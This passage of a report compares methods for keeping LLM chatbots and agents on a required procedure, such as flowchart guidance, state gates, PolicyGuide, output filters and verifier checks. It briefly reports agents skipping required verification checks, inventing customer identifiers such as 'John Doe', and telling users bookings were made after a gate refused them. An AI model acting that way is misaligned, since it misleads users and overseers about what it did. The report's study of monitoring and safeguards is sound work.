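The simplest method is to paste the flowchart into the prompt. In *FloCA*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 484 troubleshooting conversations with a simulated user. GPT-5 followed all the correct steps in order in 79.3% of conversations, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80.1%, and Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, in none.

In FloCA, a separate program stores the flowchart and gives the model the current question and its possible answers. The model matches the user's message to one of those answers. The program then follows the corresponding arrow to the next question, which the model puts into words. With this help, GPT-5 followed the correct path in 90.9% of conversations and Llama-3.3-70B in 83.0%, though Llama, the weaker model, improved far more.

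FloCA only follows arrows that exist in the flowchart, but it can still follow the wrong one. In about 8% of conversations, GPT-5 misread a user's answer and the conversation left the correct path. FloCA also can't go back if the user corrects an earlier answer.

A stricter form of guidance hides the later steps from the model. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt, using 15,475 trials of business procedures with four open models. In a procedure for verifying business customers, 31–49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that skipped most or all of the required checks. When a program gave the model one step at a time, this share fell to 0–8%.

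With single steps, the share of runs that followed the process rose across procedures from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. But a run counted as following the process if it used at least half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with single steps. Accuracy also fell on some branching procedures, by up to 21.6 percentage points, apparently because the model couldn't look ahead. The method cost 2.1–2.9 times as much.

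Hiding later steps would help the sleep chatbot less. A model can't use a company's database until it is given the query to run, but it can already describe dozens of breathing exercises and can offer one at any step.

*Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024) describes a middle course for an "AI therapist". The script has eight sections, from greeting to goodbye, each with several tasks. The model receives one section at a time and can spend several turns on it, which lets it skip a question the patient has already answered. On every turn, a model decides whether the section is complete and, if so, which one comes next.

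The researchers tried two versions, each in 50 conversations with simulated patients. One used a single model call to make both decisions and write the reply, and the other used a separate call for each job. Both versions used GPT-4o mini, which is now obsolete.

| | One call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Next section was one the script allowed | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| First reply in a new section fitted the conversation | 96.9% | 87.6% |
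| Average time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Separate calls followed the script more closely but made the conversation less smooth. For example, the therapist sometimes started a new section with a question the patient had already answered. GPT-4o judged whether the replies fitted, and no human patients took part.

More than 80% of the forbidden moves went straight from choosing an exercise to saying goodbye, nearly always because the patient disliked every exercise or wanted to stop. The model's choice was reasonable, but the flowchart had no arrow for a patient who declined. A filter with the same omission would have rejected the goodbye and kept offering exercises to someone who had refused them.

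### SOPHIE, a virtual patient

Rules can also determine what a reply should convey and leave only the wording to the model. SOPHIE, a virtual patient from the University of Rochester, works this way most of the time. She is an animated character, a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer, and clinicians practise difficult conversations with her over a video call.

Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, describe a virtual patient that combines rules with a language model. The team's earlier version based on rules alone felt scripted, and one based on a language model alone tended to wander off topic. In the current version, a program transcribes what the clinician says and compares it with patterns drawn from real cancer consultations. If one matches, the rules produce a template for the reply and an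 emotion, such as sadness or fear. GPT-3.5 Turbo then words the reply, with instructions to follow the template strictly, and the avatar shows the emotion in her face and voice.

For instance, if a clinician explains that the cancer has spread, the template might be "ask how much time is left", with the emotion "afraid". The model could turn this into "So how long are we talking about? Months?" The next clinician would hear the same question in different words. As in the generative version of Lilobot, the rules control the character's reactions and the model supplies the language.

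When no pattern matches, the model answers without a template. Haut and colleagues describe no check on its replies. An output filter would be most useful on these turns, because the rules provide no guidance and the clinician has said something the designers didn't expect.

Between June and December 2024, the team randomly assigned 51 students and clinicians to 30 minutes with either SOPHIE or reading material on the same skills. Everyone talked to an actor playing a patient before and after. The actor scored each conversation, as did four other raters who didn't know who had used SOPHIE or which conversation came first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group's overall score improved by 0.09 more than the reading group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.14. The SOPHIE group also felt more confident, at 4.31 out of 5 compared with 3.83 for the reading group.

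The trial is good evidence that half an hour with SOPHIE teaches more than half an hour of reading. It can't show that combining rules with a model beats other dialogue designs, because nobody in the trial used a purely scripted or purely generative patient. SOPHIE also gave its users personal feedback after each exercise, which the readers didn't get, and that feedback alone might account for much of the gain.

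### Limiting what the model can produce

A program can prevent unwanted sentences by restricting the model's choices while it writes. The developer, or a set of rules, defines a grammar of acceptable replies. For the sleep chatbot's second step, a tiny grammar could look like this:

```
reply    = sympathy, then question
sympathy = "That sounds exhausting."
         | "I'm sorry you had another bad night."
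question = "How many nights a week does it happen?"
         | "When did it start?"
```

This allows four replies. Suppose the model has written "That sounds exhausting." Left alone, it might give "Tonight" a 40% chance of coming next, "How" 15% and "When" 5%. The grammar permits only "How" and "When", so the program sets every other probability to zero and rescales the remaining two to 75% and 25%. In general, if *A* is the set of permitted next words, the new probability of a word *w* in *A* is

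*p*(*w*) / Σ *p*(*v*), summed over every *v* in *A*.

In *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, Fang and Jhamtani (2023) used rules to build a new grammar for each reply, based on what the system had just done and found. The language model then produced a fluent sentence that the grammar allowed. Human judges rated these replies above both rule-based and freely generated ones for fluency, relevance and truthfulness.

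If the program builds the grammar from the current state, the model can't produce a reply of the wrong type, so a separate flowchart check is redundant. However, the model has to give a permitted reply even when none fits. If the grammar only permits asking how many nights a week the user lies awake, the model will ask even if she has just told it. The developer also can't see what the model would otherwise have written, as they could by reading the drafts a filter rejects.

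Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, go further and restrict the model to choosing whole sentences. Their voice agent makes debt-collection calls in Thailand, where a collector may not reveal the debt to anyone but the debtor. As with the sleep chatbot's exercises, a sentence can be wrong now and required a minute later. The model picks numbered sentences from a catalogue that the client has approved, and a program fills in details such as the amount and speaks the sentences.

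This rules out threats and invented facts in the agent's own words. It doesn't stop the agent from mentioning the debt too early, because the whole catalogue is available throughout the call. But a final check would be much easier here than in a chatbot that writes freely. The program could look up the sentence's number in a table for the current step, so it wouldn't need a classifier, which might misread the draft.

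The team also trained a model with 9 billion parameters to follow procedures, using 2,506 conversations they generated from 297 invented procedures. They tested it on 43 scenarios from four procedures it had never seen, and it passed 15 before training and 40 afterwards. The model improved mostly at following the written procedure, such as recording the right outcome at the end of a call. It was already good at tracking what the caller said.

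A larger model with 27 billion parameters passed 37 of the 43 without any training, but it wouldn't fit on the clients' hardware. Training is therefore most attractive when the model has to be small. Training also passes any mistakes in the procedure on to the model. The training examples and the tests came from the same document, and an audit found eleven defects in it, three of which the tests could not detect.

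Zou and colleagues report weaker results for training alone. On a second set of flowcharts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on those flowcharts followed the correct path in 75.4% of conversations. The same model without that training, but with FloCA's program to store the flowchart, did so in 83.6%.

### How strongly should the state bind the model?

If a program keeps the official record of the conversation, it can show that record to the model, turn it into an instruction, or enforce it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared these options on a simulated purchasing project. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent carries out a step by writing a booking line with the right code. There were four set-ups:

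- **Transcript:** the agent has only its instructions and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** the agent also sees an accurate list of which steps are finished, open, blocked or cancelled.
- **Directive:** a program works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is finished and it shouldn't repeat it.
- **Enforced gate:** the agent gets the same directive, and the program also refuses any booking that its record forbids.

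A conversation counted as a success only if the agent made every required booking the right number of times and made no others. With ten steps, the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of conversations with the transcript, 55% with the checklist, 84% with the directive and 98% with the gate.

The checklist helped surprisingly little, so the researchers looked at moments when the user brought up a finished step under a new order number. With the transcript alone, the model repeated the work 21% of the time. The checklist cut this to 10%, and a directive next to the user's message cut it to 1%. In most of the errors, the model checked that the step's prerequisites were complete but not whether the step itself was. The same directive was less effective in the system prompt, the general instructions at the start, where the model repeated the work 9% of the time.

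The gate's 98% score is little evidence of the model's ability, because an agent that automatically booked every request would have scored at least 99% behind the same gate. The score measures whether the program's record was right, and the users' requests in these conversations were worded as the researchers' software expected.

In a harder test with 15 steps, Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests. They then added ambiguous requests, which named two permitted steps without making clear which one the user wanted. The correct response was to ask. Each figure comes from 64 conversations:

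| Strict success | Expected wording | New wording | New wording and ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% | 31% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% | 31% |
| Directive | 92% | 58% | 45% |
| Enforced gate | 100% | 78% | 50% |

New wording hurt the gate because the component that matches each request to a step began to make errors. In the gated conversations, it had matched all 1,216 requests correctly when they used the expected wording, and it still matched 1,187 (97.6%) after the rewording. Nearly all the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which it matched to a different purchase. The program then reported to the agent that a step was finished or blocked when it wasn't, and the agent left it undone. Each conversation had 19 such requests and failed if there was a single mistake, so an error rate of 2.4% was enough to make many conversations fail.

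An agent that had only the transcript interpreted the phrase correctly. The matching component used the same language model but received only the list of steps and the latest message, which may be why it did worse. Developers of flowchart filters should probably include the earlier conversation in the input to the component that labels the user's messages.

The ambiguous requests caused a different problem. The matching component correctly returned no step, so the program gave no directive. The gate then allowed either booking because both steps were permitted, and in 32 of 111 cases the agent went ahead with one of them. Since a record of permitted steps doesn't show which one the user wants, the program could instead permit only a clarifying question, like the ones Suzy asks.

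A flowchart filter would probably have more trouble than the gate did. Both depend on reading the user's message correctly, but besides that the gate only had to recognise a booking line in a fixed format, while the filter has to interpret the draft reply.

External guidance seems to matter less for stronger models. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, its success rate with the transcript alone rose from 38% to 80%, compared with 95% with the gate. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 conversations with reasoning and the transcript alone when its instructions stated that each step happens only once.

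Enforcing the program's decisions can do harm when they are often wrong. On another benchmark, the agent has to recognize from free text when to act. A gate that enforced the program's own interpretation of the text blocked about 22 actions per run by the small model Qwen3.6-35B, and 17 of those actions were correct. The model scored 55% with that gate, 63% with the transcript and 72% with the checklist.

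### PolicyGuide

In the purchasing project, all the important mistakes were bookings, but in many conversations the mistake is something the agent says, or forgets to say, long before any booking. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system for such cases. Before the conversation begins, a language model converts the company's policy into a flowchart. After each message from the customer, a second model finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent a note about it. A program stores the conversation's position on the flowchart between turns.

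The researchers tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change flights, orders or phone plans. They ran each task four times with GPT 5.4 and counted the tasks that succeeded every time:

| Succeeded in all four tries | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| Check on changes to the account only | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
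| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The retail differences are small enough to be due to chance. The telecom result is striking and the most relevant to a health chatbot. Telecom support mostly involves asking customers to try something on their phone and then checking whether it worked. The agent makes few changes itself, so a check on those changes rarely applies.

Giving the agent the flowchart in its own prompt, without the second model, had mixed results. Full success in telecom rose from 25.0% to 32.5% on a smaller set of tasks, while PolicyGuide reached 67.5%. In retail, full success with the flowchart in the prompt fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. This agrees with the findings on FloCA and the purchasing project that a model with a flowchart in its prompt often fails to apply it at the right moment.

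Two of the researchers also wrote out the correct order of steps for each telecom task and counted the tries that both succeeded and followed it. The agent did both in 56.2% of tries with PolicyGuide, compared with 17.5% on its own and 13.1% with a check on its changes. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent still failed or departed from the procedure in nearly half of its tries.

PolicyGuide's notes only advise the agent. The program removes the first unauthorised change that the agent attempts after a customer's message, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. Kang and colleagues recommend against using PolicyGuide as the only safeguard where mistakes would be serious. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 to each conversation.

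### Checks on words and checks on actions

An action such as a booking has an exact form, so code can compare its date and account number with a log and refuse it before anything happens. The meaning of a sentence is harder to determine, as the sleep chatbot's problems with "one of hers should be fine" showed. Results from systems that block actions therefore tend to overstate how reliably a program could block sentences.

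The two kinds of check also fail differently. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can keep a conversation within its procedure only if it runs before every point where the agent could first go wrong. A check on bookings doesn't meet this condition, because the agent may already have given an instruction too early or skipped a question. An output filter meets it for anything the chatbot says, since it examines every draft, but it is far from a perfect checker.

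A service that both talks and acts needs checks on its replies and its actions. Otherwise the two can disagree, as they did in Airbnb's earlier support assistant. When the gate in the purchasing project refused bookings by Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 replies still read as though the bookings had been made. This problem disappeared when the program reported the refusal to the agent in the same turn.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how blocking affects the rest of a task. They tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark that Kang and colleagues used. In the full set-up, one model planned each move, proposed it and checked it against the policy. If the check failed, the agent could revise its proposal, but after three attempts the program accepted the last one even if it had failed. A task counted as a "safe success"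 if the agent finished it without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Success without checker | Success with checker | Safe success without | Safe success with | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
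| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The checker reduced overall success only slightly, although the paper's title suggests a larger drop. It required two to three times as many tokens and barely improved safety.

Sah and colleagues stress that agents rarely recovered after a block, with success rates from about 21% down to nearly zero, but this seems to be mostly because the models were weak. The models succeeded in only 21.3% of conversations with no rejection or technical error, compared with 18.7% of those with a rejection but no technical error. A current model might revise a blocked action without trouble.

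Safe success was so low mainly because the agents invented information. When one retail customer hesitated to give identifying details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. GPT-OSS-20B made up such details in about 94% of its retail conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the checker intercepted 94% of improper actions in the same setting. Sah and colleagues sensibly propose having code confirm that every identifier in an action appeared earlier in a tool's results. This is easy to do for identifiers such as account numbers, but there is no real equivalent for checking a sympathetic sentence.

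### The case for each, and for both

A final check works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. If the program has the right state, the check stops every exercise its rules recognise from reaching the user before the screening, whichever model writes the drafts and however cleverly a user coaxes it. No prompt can guarantee this, though the check will miss any exercise its rules don't recognise. The purchasing project also showed that the effect of guidance can depend heavily on details such as where an instruction appears, so a developer who changes the model can't assume that old prompts will work as well.

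Guiding the model beforehand allows more realistic replies than filtering them afterwards. If a user says she cried in the car park, a model instructed to introduce a screening can mention that in the same reply, while a filter can only replace a bad draft with a line scripted without her in mind. Guidance can also prompt the model to ask a required question. A filter that detects that the question is missing still needs a scripted line or another draft to add it.

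A rough calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose that 10% of an unguided model's drafts break a rule, that guidance reduces this to 2%, and that the filter catches 90% of bad drafts and falsely rejects 2% of good ones:

| | Replies shown that break a rule | Scripted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0% |
| Guidance only | 2% | 0% |
| Filter only | 1% | 10.8% |
| Both | 0.2% | 3.8% |

With these figures, adding guidance to a filter removes about two thirds of the scripted lines and four fifths of the remaining violations. The number of false rejections barely changes, as with a switch to a better model, so their share of all rejections rises from a sixth to about half.

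The bottom row assumes that the filter catches the same share of bad drafts with or without guidance, which is too optimistic if the filter and the guidance use the same state. Suppose half of the bad drafts that remain after guidance, or 1% of all drafts, come from a wrong state, such as the screening recorded as clear for the user who wrote about not waking up. The program then prompts the model to teach an exercise, and the filter approves the draft. If the filter passes every such draft, users see violations in 1.1% of replies instead of 0.2%.

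An unguided model might have asked about what she wrote. The filter would have rejected that question, because the step for teaching an exercise doesn't permit it, but the rejection would have been a sign that the model's reply conflicted with the program's record. Guidance removes this warning along with the unwanted drafts. One way to keep the warning is to have a second model assess from the recent conversation, without seeing the record, whether the screening came out clear. If its result differs from the record, the case goes to a person or back to the screening questions.
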